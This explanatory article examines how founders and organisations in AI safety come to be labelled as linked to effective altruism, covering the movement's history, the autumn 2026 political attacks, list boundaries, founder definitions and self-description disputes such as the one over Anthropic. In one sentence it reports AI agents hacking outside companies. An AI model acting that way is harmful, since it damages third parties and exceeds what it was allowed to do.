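# How AI safety founders are classified as linked to effective altruism

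## What effective altruism is and why people count its links to AI safety

Effective altruism (EA) is a social movement and research field whose participants use evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good, then try to act on what they find. Its founders in Oxford chose the name in 2011. People in the movement have paid for malaria nets, campaigned against cages for hens and worked on the risks of artificial intelligence. Researchers and advocates in the field of AI safety try to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Effective altruists have funded AI safety, worked in it and started organisations in it, so journalists, politicians and scholars often call a founder or an organisation "EA-linked". The label has no agreed definition, and estimates of how much of the field it fits differ widely.

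### Origins and definition

The argument behind effective altruism dates from 1972, before the movement had its name, when the philosopher Peter Singer asked readers to imagine walking past a child drowning in a shallow pond. Anyone would surely jump in, even if it ruined their shoes. Singer holds that people in rich countries constantly do the equivalent of walking past, because their donations could save lives elsewhere. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026), he credits this thought experiment with helping to inspire the Oxford students who founded the movement.

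Accounts of when effective altruism began vary slightly. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, start from 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill set up Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. In a 2014 post, *The history of the term ‘effective altruism’*, MacAskill explains that the name came two years later, when Giving What We Can and a new careers project, 80,000 Hours, needed a name for the single charity they wanted to register so that they could hire staff. At the time, the usual term for someone who tried to live this way was the tongue-in-cheek "super-hardcore do-gooder". In December 2011 seventeen people voted, and "Centre for Effective Altruism" beat candidates such as "Rational Altruist Community" and "Effective Utilitarian Community".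 They intended the Centre to be a legal entity with no public presence, but the phrase spread. MacAskill thinks that a TED talk by Singer, released in 2013, did the most to establish it.

No official definition came with the name. MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, collected five earlier attempts, which disagreed even on whether effective altruism is a moral claim or an activity. He then proposed a definition in two parts:

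1. the use of evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, where "good" means, as a working assumption, wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally;
2. the use of those findings to try to improve the world.

The first part describes an intellectual project and the second a practical one, and neither includes a duty. MacAskill left out any requirement to make sacrifices, partly because 80% of the movement's leaders who answered a 2015 survey didn't want one in the definition. He compared defining the term to engineering. He wanted a definition that fitted what people already described as effective altruists were doing, and that people with very different moral views could accept. A definition that broad is poorly suited to classifying people. For example, a health economist who compares treatments by lives saved per pound, and then campaigns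 for the best one, might satisfy both parts without ever having heard the term.

### How AI risk became one of the causes

Effective altruists usually choose problems by how large, tractable and neglected they are. *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's main website, applies this test to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems further human values even when the systems equal or exceed human abilities. The leading AI companies aim to build systems at least as good as people at every task, and if that goes badly, people could lose control of them. Yet only a few thousand researchers work on alignment, while hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, work on making AI more powerful. By this reasoning, an additional person does much more good working on alignment.

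Another argument comes from longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Far more people may live in the future than have lived so far, and a catastrophe that ended humanity would prevent all of them from being born. Longtermism explains why a movement that began with charity pledges came to take a speculative technological danger so seriously, though many effective altruists reject it or work on something else, such as global health or farm animal welfare.

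Advocates of effective altruism have claimed credit for developments in AI safety. MacAskill wrote that in 2016 the community gave "significant impetus and support" to technical AI safety as a mainstream part of machine learning research. *Effective altruism in depth*, on the movement's own website, lists several AI projects as examples of effective altruism in practice, and critics could use it to start a long list of EA-linked organisations. The examples include Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and the alignment teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

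### The rationalist community

Another account gives some of that credit to a different group, the rationalists. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the field back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for AI in 2000, eleven years before the vote in Oxford. It was founded to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, turned to the dangers in 2005, and was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The rationalist community grew up around Yudkowsky's essays and the shared blog LessWrong in the late 2000s and early 2010s. Its members try to reason better, value uncomfortable truths and like to quantify things. Campos and Schiff also report that *Superintelligence* drew largely on ideas from MIRI and from Bostrom's own institute at Oxford. Both institutes predate the name "effective altruism", so the book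 can be counted as part of either community's history.

The two communities drew together during the 2010s. According to Campos and Schiff, power shifted in 2015 and 2016 from the circle around MIRI towards people from effective altruism, who thought the technical problem less hopeless and expected AI to improve gradually rather than in a sudden leap. Individuals also link the two communities. Readers of MacAskill's 2014 post pointed out that Yudkowsky had used the phrase "effective altruist" in 2007. When the Centre for Effective Altruism asked leaders to endorse its definition, Nate Soares of MIRI endorsed it as an individual, not on behalf of the institute, while the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, endorsed it as an organisation.

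In *EA Safety* (2026), the blogger Venkatesh Rao, who has known many rationalists for nearly twenty years, calls their whole community the "EA formation" and dates its start to Overcoming Bias, a blog from 2006–07. This label affects any count of founders linked to effective altruism because it places MIRI inside the movement. In Campos and Schiff's history, MIRI instead began a separate line, and its founder could not have been called an effective altruist in 2000 because the movement did not yet exist.

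### The institutions

People often cite contact with six organizations as evidence that someone is linked to effective altruism, because such contact can leave a record that outsiders can find.

- Giving What We Can runs the 10% pledge. By 2019 more than 3,500 people had taken it.
- The Centre for Effective Altruism organises conferences, supports hundreds of student and city groups, and runs the movement's main website.
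- EA Global is the Centre's own conference series. Together with the EAGx conferences, which the Centre supports, it brings together thousands of people, according to Giving What We Can's *Centre for Effective Altruism*.
- The EA Forum is an online discussion site that the Centre builds and moderates. People publish research there, and a good deal of criticism of the movement.
- 80,000 Hours gives career advice. *Take action*, a guide on the movement's website, recommends its planning course and its individual coaching.
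- Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and a leading funder of AI safety. *Effective altruism in depth* describes it as a foundation "inspired by effective altruism".

### No membership roll

*Frequent questions & honest objections*, also on the movement's website, says that effective altruism has no central authority and no membership or participation requirements. Some people see themselves as part of the movement, others take up its ideas without identifying with it, and some never attend anything the Centre runs. *Effective altruism in depth* gives a broader definition, under which anyone who applies the movement's principles to find better ways of helping others "is participating in effective altruism", however little time or money they give. By that definition, a founder could be participating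 while sincerely denying any connection to the movement.

Effective altruism has no leader or spokesperson, according to *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), a story by the news agency AFP published by eNCA. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, told the agency that this is a good thing, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Nobody holds membership records like a political party's or has the standing to rule on doubtful cases, so everyone has to infer who belongs. People inside the movement may know more about a given founder than a journalist does, but they too are judging from what the founder believes, attends, or says.

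Effective altruism has no membership roll, so even basic statistics about its members can't come from a random sample. For example, Nolan and Forlini use a 2024 survey to describe members as 70% left-leaning and 68.8% male, with an average age of 32.4. MacAskill treated the results of a 2017 survey with 1,843 respondents as only suggestive, because anyone could choose to answer it.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

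For most of effective altruism's history, few people outside the movement cared who belonged to it. That changed in September 2026. After several incidents in which AI agents hacked outside companies, the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development. President Trump dismissed the fear of AI as a hoax, and officials attacked effective altruism by name. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) describes the first attacks. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the movement and the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump and used to be the administration's AI czar, argued that organisations linked to effective altruism belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that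 lobbies for tougher regulation and would make the United States less competitive. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric". *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that later that month a memo circulating in the White House named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a builder of the movement's network.

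The administration's stated worry was that AI safety rules would let China pull ahead. Nolan and Forlini also saw attacks on the movement as a tactic to discredit public anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. If they are right, labeling a group "EA-linked" lets opponents criticize the group instead of responding to its safety proposals.

In *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, published in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, Futrelle (2026) wrote that the movement's excesses were far worse than AI doomerism. In November, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI. This was nearly the reverse of Sacks's complaint, which was about groups that press for regulation. Sacks and Williams could both be right about different people, but each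 charge depends on someone having decided which links count.

The movement's defenders mostly responded by pointing to its other work. Singer contrasted its record on malaria and other causes of early death with the administration's cuts to foreign aid, though he also said that effective altruists had been right about AI for some time. Abi Olvera, who first attended one of the movement's conferences in 2017, argued in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026) that the public was judging it by its loudest minority, and that many members, including some who work in AI safety, do not believe AI will kill everyone. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis but that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety". He added that global health and development had received much more money for many years.

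Robinson was describing how much of effective altruism is AI safety, so his point can be correct without settling the dispute over founders, which concerns how much of AI safety is effective altruism. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the movement has 10,000 people, that 100 of them have founded AI safety organisations, and that the field has 200 founders in all. Those 100 people are 1% of the movement but half of the field's founders. A defender who quotes the first figure and a critic who quotes the second are both accurate.

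To get the second figure, though, someone has to decide which of the 200 count as "EA-linked", and the label gives little guidance on what qualifies a founder. Scribner applies it to Open Philanthropy without stating a rule. On Anthropic, he cites *Time*'s reporting that the company's early staff and funders had deep ties to effective altruism, and adds that neither Dario Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has identified as an effective altruist. The Amodeis would count if the rule were based on funders and colleagues, but not if it were based on how founders describe themselves.

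## Which organisations and founders are in the count

A claim such as "40% of AI safety founders are EA-linked" depends on both the criterion for "EA-linked" and the list of founders used as the denominator. Two people who agree on how to classify every founder can still report very different shares if one of them starts with a longer list.

Koehler (2025), in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, argued that 80,000 Hours should keep teaching ideas from effective altruism while it focuses on AI. One reader replied that the movement's presence in AI work depends on which areas you count. The reader described institutes that try to prevent "AI doom" as a small niche and expected nearly all of them to be aligned with the movement. To the reader, the people with the most influence over how companies build AI didn't seem particularly aligned. The reader also suspected that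 effective altruists were very rare among researchers who study cultural bias or the job market.

### The boundary problem

Before researchers can describe a group, they have to decide who is in it. *The Boundary Specification Problem in Network Analysis* (Laumann, Marsden and colleagues, 1983) describes two ways for sociologists who study networks to do this. In the realist approach, the group is whoever its members recognise as belonging. In the nominalist approach, the analyst chooses a rule that suits the question, and the people it includes need not think of themselves as a group.

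A realist list of AI safety organisations would come from asking people in the field to name them. Members may disagree, as Kossinets (2008) notes in *Effects of missing data in social networks*, and they may give some colleagues more weight than others. A researcher who met most of her colleagues through effective altruism could easily forget a university security lab. A nominalist list might contain every organisation with at least one full-time employee working to reduce risks from advanced AI. Its contents would depend heavily on the wording of this rule, even though the rule looks more neutral. Changing "risks" to "extinction risks" could remove dozens of organisations.

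Analysts who impose a rule can choose from several kinds. Marin and Wellman (2009), in *Social Network Analysis*, illustrate them with researchers who study heart disease. An analyst could include everyone who holds a certain position, such as a job in a hospital cardiology department, or everyone who attended certain events, such as two cardiology conferences in three years. Or the analyst could start with a few people who clearly belong, add their collaborators, then add the collaborators' collaborators, and so on.

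For AI safety founders, starting with a few people and following their ties is the riskiest of these methods. If an analyst starts with organisations funded by Coefficient Giving and adds everyone who has worked with their founders, the population will be full of people with ties to effective altruism before the analyst applies any criterion. Sampling from events has a similar problem because people choose whether to attend, and a list from EA Global would be useless for this purpose.

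Kossinets also explains why these shares can't be given a reliable margin of error. An inclusion rule produces a non-random sample, so it is almost impossible to estimate how much error the rule introduced.

The count is easiest to defend when its boundary fits the claim being tested. Small, Perry and colleagues (2021), in *From Edward O. Laumann, Peter V. Marsden, and David Prensky*, summarise the original argument that network data are valid only to the extent that their boundaries match the social system under study. David Sacks complained about groups that lobby for regulation, so testing his claim requires a list of advocacy and policy groups. Williams complained about closeness to AI companies, which calls for a list of companies. A percentage for "AI safety" as a whole doesn't settle either complaint.

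### What the existing lists contain

There is no official register of AI safety organisations, so anyone who wants a population has to make a list or borrow one.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that about 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. McAleese looked for organisations that focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks) or contributed significantly to it. He found them with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then visited their websites to estimate staff numbers. His tables give a founding year for each entry and include company safety teams, professors' research groups, start-ups, government institutes and two researchers who work under their own names.

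The tables need some cleaning before use. One copy of the post lists 45 non-technical organisations with 489 staff, and another lists 49 with 500. The 70 technical entries and the shorter non-technical list add up to 115, but six organisations appear in both tables and Apart Research appears twice in the technical one, so there are 108 distinct organisations.

The map on AISafety.com has a narrower purpose but a much wider range of entries. The site's front page, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, describes its lists as focused on preventing human extinction from AI. *Map of AI Safety v2*, which announced the current version in April 2025, sets out 16 categories, including blogs, podcasts, funding and career support. Some entries are effective altruism's own institutions, including Giving What We Can, the EA Forum and the 80,000 Hours job board. An analyst who counted every entry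 would therefore be treating parts of the movement as evidence of its influence.

According to *AI Safety World*, the map's makers required each entry in the earlier version to count reducing existential risk from AI among its goals, to have produced at least one output, and to still be active. Strictly applied, this rule excludes most groups that work on bias or privacy. The current map is looser about companies, since it includes xAI and DeepSeek, which "basically don't have safety teams" according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), written by a contractor who spent several weeks mapping the field for MATS, a research training programme.

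*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares research papers in AI safety with papers in AI ethics, a field more concerned with injustice and with harms that AI already causes. For AI ethics, it uses all 1,775 papers from the field's two main conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the study extends an existing collection with work from 35 labs and individual researchers, for a total of 1,780 papers. Selecting AI ethics papers by conference works for comparing papers, but it doesn't produce a list of AI ethics founders to compare with the safety founders.

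| | McAleese | AISafety.com map, March 2026 | Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety teams | Staff estimates for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta | Whole companies, including xAI and DeepSeek | Papers from Anthropic, DeepMind, Google Research, OpenAI and Meta |
| University groups | More than a dozen, many under one professor's name | Some, such as groups at MIT and New York University | Some, such as groups at Princeton and Tsinghua |
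| AI ethics bodies | A few, such as the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute | Neither of those two | None, because the ethics papers come from conferences |
| For-profit evaluators and security firms | Several, including Gray Swan, Lakera and Virtue AI | Gray Swan, but not Lakera or Virtue AI | None |
| Campaign groups | Yes, such as PauseAI | Yes, along with blogs, podcasts and video channels | None |

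All three lists can easily leave out venture-backed evaluators. None includes Andon Labs, a start-up that builds evaluations of AI agents. It is plausible but unproven that founders of such companies are less likely to have come through effective altruism. If so, leaving them out raises the share of founders classified as linked to it.

Other boundaries are possible. Campos and Schiff define their sector as those who try to reduce extreme AI risks "through and with private philanthropy". That scope suits a chapter on philanthropy, but it is a poor one for testing links to effective altruism, because money from a leading funder of the field may itself count as a link. *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape* aims to cover civil society, industry and government together, but few people would consider everyone on such a map part of AI safety.

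### Lists made inside the community

McAleese's analysis and the first version of the AISafety.com map, titled *aisafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem*, both appeared on the EA Forum. A bounty from Nonlinear, which funds and supports AI safety projects and is listed on the current map, paid for that first version. McAleese and the map's makers invited readers to send in anything missing. This helps improve the lists, but EA Forum readers are more likely to know about organisations whose founders also read the forum.

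The effect can be large even if nobody intends it. Suppose the field has 200 organisations, of which 80 (40%) are EA-linked. A compiler finds 90% of the linked ones, because friends mention them, but only half of the others. Even if the compiler classifies every organisation on the list correctly, it will have 72 linked organisations and 60 unlinked ones, so the linked share will be 55%.

Comparing the lists would be a better test of their completeness if they had been compiled independently. McAleese, whose list includes MATS, thanked Ryan Kidd of MATS for data on organisations. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose their labs partly from a 2024 review of technical AI safety that McAleese co-wrote. Lists connected in this way may all be missing the same organisations, so a large overlap doesn't show that they are close to complete.

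I wouldn't want to overstate the bias: these lists do contain plenty of outsiders.

McAleese's tables include the European AI Office, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the AI Now Institute. Nobody has measured how biased the lists are, or whether they are all biased in the same direction.

### How adding AI ethics groups changes the share

If, as a hypothetical, 54 of the 108 organisations in the cleaned tables were EA-linked, the share would be 50%. A critic might argue that AI ethics groups also try to make AI safer, and adding 27 of them, none with an EA link, would lower the share to 40%. Another might argue that professors' research groups aren't really organisations, and removing 18 unlinked ones from the original 108 would raise the share to 60%.

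| Population | EA-linked | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list without 18 university groups | 54 | 90 | 60% |
| Original list | 54 | 108 | 50% |
| Original list plus 27 AI ethics groups | 54 | 135 | 40% |

Every row includes the same 54 organisations, with the same founders. Adding any batch of organisations lowers the share that are linked whenever that share is smaller in the batch than in the existing list.

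People disagree about whether the ethics groups belong in the count. Campos and Schiff treat AI ethics and AI safety as distinct communities, but grant that both worry about privacy, misinformation and independent auditing, and that any short description mischaracterises many of the people involved. An analyst can defend including or excluding the ethics groups, but should decide before seeing how the choice changes the percentage. Choices like this explain part of the difference between critics' totals and insiders' totals.

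### Founders, organisations or staff

The result also depends on whether organisations or staff are counted. If each organisation counts once, a researcher working alone counts as much as the UK AI Security Institute, which has 50 technical staff in McAleese's table. If staff are counted instead, the six largest technical entries (the institute, Apart Research, Anthropic, METR, Google DeepMind and Goodfire) make up about a third of the total, with 220 of the 645 staff. Reclassifying one of them could then change the result more than reclassifying ten small nonprofits.

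Staff numbers are the least reliable figures in the tables. McAleese put the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at 25, but a reader who works there thought perhaps a quarter of that was relevant. He gave the China AI Safety and Development Association 10 staff, whereas *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* describes it as a network with no staff. The same notes mention Non-Trivial, a programme for young researchers that puts an estimated 10–25% of its effort into AI risk. They also mention one person who appeared in senior positions at four organisations.

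Counting staff shows how many people work at organisations with EA-linked founders, but those employees may have no link themselves. For a claim about who founded the field, the natural unit is the founder, counted once however many organisations they started. A count of organisations is also useful, provided that the analyst has a rule for cases where only some co-founders are linked to EA.

### Who is a founder

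People in the field use the term "AI safety founder" in different ways. Some think first of those who started Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, while others mean people who set up research nonprofits and training programmes. A workable definition is someone who helped to set up an organisation and whom the organisation or a public record from the time names as a founder or co-founder. This leaves out early employees, board members and funders, even influential ones. The person with four senior positions, for example, often got them by funding the organisations.

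An analyst who counts founders can classify each co-founder separately. One who counts organisations must decide whether one linked co-founder is enough, or whether a majority or all of them must be linked. This choice can change the result a lot. Suppose each organisation has four founders, and each founder has a 30% chance of being linked, independently of the others. If one linked founder is enough, 76% of organisations count (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with fewer than 1% if all four must be linked (0.3⁴). People tend to found organisations with friends and colleagues, so the real gap would be smaller, but requiring only one linked founder would still give a higher figure.

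A founder who leaves an organisation still counts as its founder. Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, left, and then co-founded Safe Superintelligence, so he is a founder of both but one person in a count of people. A new chief executive doesn't become a founder by taking over.

Ought was a nonprofit that researched ways to improve reasoning with AI. In September 2023 it spun off Elicit as a separate company, sold it the intellectual property and transferred most of its staff. Counting both gives the same group of people two entries for what was largely one project, but counting only Ought leaves out a company with its own investors. The cleanest solution is to count Elicit as a separate organisation, because it is legally independent, but to count anyone who founded both only once.

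A reasonable rule is to count a company's founders only if safety was part of its stated purpose from the start. Otherwise the analyst can count whoever set up the safety team, or leave the company out. Meta, for example, is on McAleese's list because it has a safety team, which he put at five people. Mark Zuckerberg founded Meta by the definition above, but it would be odd to call him an AI safety founder. Applying the rule takes judgement in cases like DeepMind, which Campos and Schiff describe both as the first AI company with the stated mission of developing artificial general intelligence and as closely linked to MIRI from its inception. Nonprofits are usually easier to classify, because they have to state a purpose.

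Ministers and officials set up government institutes, and nobody normally calls them founders. The UK AI Security Institute can stay in a count of organisations, but it adds no one to a count of founders. The two counts therefore cover slightly different sets of organisations even when they start from the same list.

### When the link existed

"Is linked to effective altruism" can mean that a founder had a link at some point in their life, had one when they founded the organisation, or has one now. Consider three invented founders:

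| Founder | Ever linked | Linked at founding | Linked now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran a student group in 2014, left the movement in 2017, founded an organisation in 2020 | Yes | No | No |
| Founded an organisation in 2016 while active in the movement, left in 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Founded an organisation in 2021 with no link, joined the movement in 2024 and is still active | Yes | No | Yes |

All three founders have been linked to effective altruism at some time, but only one was linked at founding, and only one, a different person, is linked now. The count of founders ever linked is the highest because it includes everyone in the other two counts. For a fixed list of founders, it can only rise, because past links still count. The count of current links can rise or fall, and the count at founding should change only if new evidence appears.

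The claim that effective altruists founded much of AI safety concerns founders' links to the movement when they started their organisations. A later tie can't have led anyone to start an organisation, although it might matter to a journalist asking whose advice the founder takes today. The founders of DeepMind (founded in 2010), MIRI and Bostrom's institute don't count as linked on this test, because all three organisations are older than the movement's name. An analyst could count earlier ties to the people who went on to build the movement, but would need to say so.

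Founding dates can differ between sources and within a single source. Campos and Schiff date the Oxford institute to 2003, while McAleese dates it to 2005. McAleese's technical table also lists MIRI as founded in 2000 and closed in 2024, while his non-technical table lists it as founded in 2024, the year he gives for the start of its advocacy work. Anyone who used the 2024 founding date could count MIRI as EA-linked at founding because of ties formed long after Yudkowsky started it.

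The list also needs a date, because organisations close. *AI Safety World* had a rule of removing organisations that had stopped working, whereas *Map of AI Safety v2* added a graveyard for them. A count of who founded the field has to include closed organisations, unlike a count of who runs it today, because their founders may have been more or less likely to be effective altruists than the founders of organisations that survived.

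## Self-description and shared beliefs

The simplest way to classify founders is by whether they call themselves effective altruists. Journalists and critics more often go by what founders believe, or seem to believe, about AI and the future. People often confuse these criteria, although they can lead to opposite classifications. For example, a founder who thinks AI could end humanity but says "I'm not an effective altruist" is EA-linked by belief but not by self-description.

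Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, mixes self-description and shared beliefs in one sentence. He sorts the staff who became rich when Anthropic went public in November 2026 into out-and-out effective altruists, those "hiding in plain sight" and those who are at least "EA-curious". An analyst could identify the out-and-out effective altruists by asking staff whether they are effective altruists. Those in hiding presumably don't use the label, so Shultz must be using some other evidence to classify them. If a denial counts as hiding, nothing a person says could show that they were misclassified.

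### Taking founders at their word

One reason to classify founders by how they describe themselves is that they know which ideas persuaded them, why they started the organisation and whether they feel part of a movement, while outsiders have to guess. Effective altruism has no membership rules, so there is no record that could override a founder's answer. Many people think it unfair to apply a label to someone who rejects it, particularly when officials are using that label as an accusation. Self-descriptions are also practical to use, because an interview quote has a date and a wording, and two analysts will usually code it the same way.

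The main weakness of self-description is that people drop a label when it starts to hurt them. A founder who hoped for a government contract in autumn 2026 had an obvious reason to avoid being called an effective altruist. Applicants also had a reason to sound more committed than they were when the movement had a good reputation and plenty of money to give away. So the share of founders who call themselves effective altruists could halve in a few years while their beliefs, friends and work stayed the same.

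### The dispute over Anthropic

In early 2025 *Wired* magazine quoted two people at Anthropic on effective altruism. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and one of its founders, said she was no expert on it, didn't "identify with that terminology" and thought the term a bit outdated. Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization or anything".

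On 30 March, a pseudonymous EA Forum user, burner2 (2025), objected in *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*. The user accepted that Amodei and her brother Dario could choose not to identify with the movement, but thought it dishonest to suggest that the company had no strong ties to it. The ties burner2 listed included charitable pledges, the company's early investors and Daniela Amodei's marriage to Holden Karnofsky, whom Fortune (2025) described as closely associated with effective altruism. As evidence of shared beliefs, burner2 cited Anthropic's first stated value, which is to make decisions that "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run", and its hiring of someone to lead work on the welfare of AI models, a subject that burner2 thought few people outside the movement discussed. The user thought Anthropic's leaders could simply have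 said that the movement's principles motivated many people there.

Daniela Amodei was describing herself in the present tense, so her remark to *Wired* shows that she did not identify as an effective altruist in 2025, but not whether she ever had. Askell's remark in the same article was about the company and doesn't show whether she considers herself an effective altruist. She is also an early employee, not a founder, so Amodei's remark is the article's one piece of evidence for a count of founders.

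Nick Laing, who replied to the post, tried to fill that gap by quoting the couple's 2017 wedding page, which he thought Daniela Amodei had written. On it, the couple called themselves "excited about effective altruism". Ben West, another forum user, thought most people would see criticising someone over a wedding website as a low blow. He added that several people he had wanted to hire for leadership jobs in the movement had turned them down because they didn't want forum users picking over their personal lives. If he is right, other effective altruists are responsible for some of the drawbacks of the label. The wedding page is also weaker evidence than it looks, because plenty of people are excited about a movement without considering themselves part of it. An analyst who counts enthusiasm as evidence of a link for one founder has to do the same for all of them.

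Other replies defended the remarks. One said that "effective altruism" can mean either a particular social community or simply a wish to do good, and that someone can honestly disown the community while still wanting to do good. It compared Anthropic to a company with a formerly Catholic founder and some Catholic investors and staff. The founder could truthfully say that it wasn't a Catholic company. Critics answered that the remarks could mislead even if literally true, because a reader who knew nothing about Anthropic might picture somewhere like Google, where you occasionally meet an effective altruist in the cafeteria.

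The most informative reply came from an Anthropic employee who posts as RavenclawPrefect, identifies as an effective altruist and knows many colleagues who do. They called the company "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company", but vastly less so than actual EA organisations. They thought the *Wired* quotes were misleading in isolation, though they acknowledged that journalists can pick out the worst thing a person has said. They also pointed out that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic comes from people associated with effective altruism.

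If the employee is right, a link can be a matter of degree, and a yes-or-no criterion hides this. On a hypothetical scale from 0, for an ordinary company, to 10, for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the employee's description would fit a 4 or a 6 equally well. An analyst with a cutoff of 3 would count Anthropic as linked and one with a cutoff of 7 would not, even if they agreed about everything that happens there. The same applies to founders, who range from people who organised their lives around the movement to people who liked a book about it. Daniela Amodei has since compared her own position to overlapping with a political ideology in some ways without having a political affiliation.

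Two outside descriptions of Anthropic also differ in which period they cover, so both could be right. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, describes its origins, saying it was "born out of the effective altruist movement". Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, writes that effective altruists are now one group among its staff, alongside people hoping to profit from the share sale, and that the company has split acrimoniously from the safety movement that helped create it.

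### "EA-adjacent"

Some people call themselves "EA-adjacent", meaning that they share ideas or contacts with the movement but don't claim to belong to it. Founders who use the phrase are hard to classify because they decline the label while saying they are close to the movement. A strict analyst would record that they don't identify as effective altruists, but most people would call that closeness a link.

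A popular explanation on the EA Forum is that people call themselves "EA-adjacent" in reaction to the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud, had been a proud effective altruist and one of the movement's largest funders. According to this argument, people who had happily called themselves effective altruists began to say "adjacent" after the collapse, although their views and work hadn't changed. The forum writer who developed the argument, in response to the Anthropic dispute, called the reaction a kind of trauma. In the writer's view, effective altruists had built their lives around the movement, so they imagined that everyone else blamed it for the fraud, when most outsiders had barely heard of it. The writer also thought the evasion was self-defeating, because anyone who knows enough to ask about a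 person's links can usually look them up.

If this is right, an analyst should treat most "adjacent" founders as effective altruists who have stopped saying so. But people who replied gave several other reasons for keeping a distance:

- One had identified with the movement since 2012 and gave up the label before FTX collapsed, feeling that its leaders hadn't lived up to its values.
- The same person compared the label to telling someone who has only ever met Mormons that you are a Christian. The statement may be true, but the listener will get the wrong idea.
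- Another thought that Anthropic's staff were more likely to be distancing themselves from effective altruists' opinions on AI, since many in the movement doubt that anyone should be building such systems at all.
- Some want to seem impartial. People discount a baseball prediction if they know it comes from a Yankees fan.
- In Britain, according to one reply, many people who worked on the movement's causes avoided the label even before 2020, because they thought of effective altruism as a question to ask and not as an identity.

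Dates can help separate these explanations. A founder who said "adjacent" in 2019 can't have been reacting to FTX's collapse in 2022. One who called themselves an effective altruist in 2021 and "adjacent" in 2023 may have been, though a change of mind would look the same. Even the founder may not know the reason. One forum user who sometimes says "EA-adjacent" listed status, job prospects and a wish to persuade people as possible motives, and suspected that people tell themselves a more flattering story. This weakens the argument that the person always knows best.

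### Never, no longer and no answer

"Doesn't identify as an effective altruist" can describe someone who never did, someone who used to, or someone who won't say. These cases should have separate codes. Someone who never identified with the movement doesn't meet the criterion at any date, but someone who stopped may still have been an effective altruist when they founded the organisation. The code should be "unknown" when a founder declines to answer or nobody has asked them.

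Matt Reardon, who posts on the forum as Mjreard, replied to burner2 that honesty requires people who have left to acknowledge that they were once involved. Such acknowledgments would make analysts' work easier. But people have ordinary reasons for not discussing their affiliations with a journalist, and a refusal isn't evidence of an undisclosed affiliation.

Founders who haven't said whether they are effective altruists can easily affect the result more than all the others. In a hypothetical group of 100 founders, 20 say they are effective altruists, 15 say they used to be, 35 say they never were and 30 have said nothing. The share classified as linked to effective altruism depends on how the analyst counts those 30.

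| Treatment of the 30 silent founders | Identify now | Have ever identified |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as "no" | 20% | 35% |
| Left out of the calculation | 29% | 50% |
| Counted as "yes" | 50% | 65% |

Founders who gave an answer are correctly classified in all of these figures. Treating silence as "no" is the most common shortcut, and it gives the lowest figures. Leaving out the silent founders assumes they are similar to the others, but people with an awkward affiliation probably have more reason to keep quiet. An honest report would give the range, here 20–50% for current identification, and the number of unknowns.

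### What surveys have asked

An anonymous survey could avoid some of this, because founders could answer without being named in the press. The closest example is probably AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, which covers two questionnaires from 2024. About 125 alignment researchers with current grant funding answered one, and about 250 effective altruists who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause answered the other. Of the alignment researchers, 18% said they were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation, so the sample probably includes some founders.

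AE Studio designed the surveys to compare two groups, not to measure their overlap. It limited the second questionnaire to effective altruists who did no technical alignment work, so an alignment researcher who was also a committed effective altruist would appear only among the researchers. AE Studio asked respondents in each group how much they had engaged with that group's community, but it does not report how many alignment researchers called themselves effective altruists.

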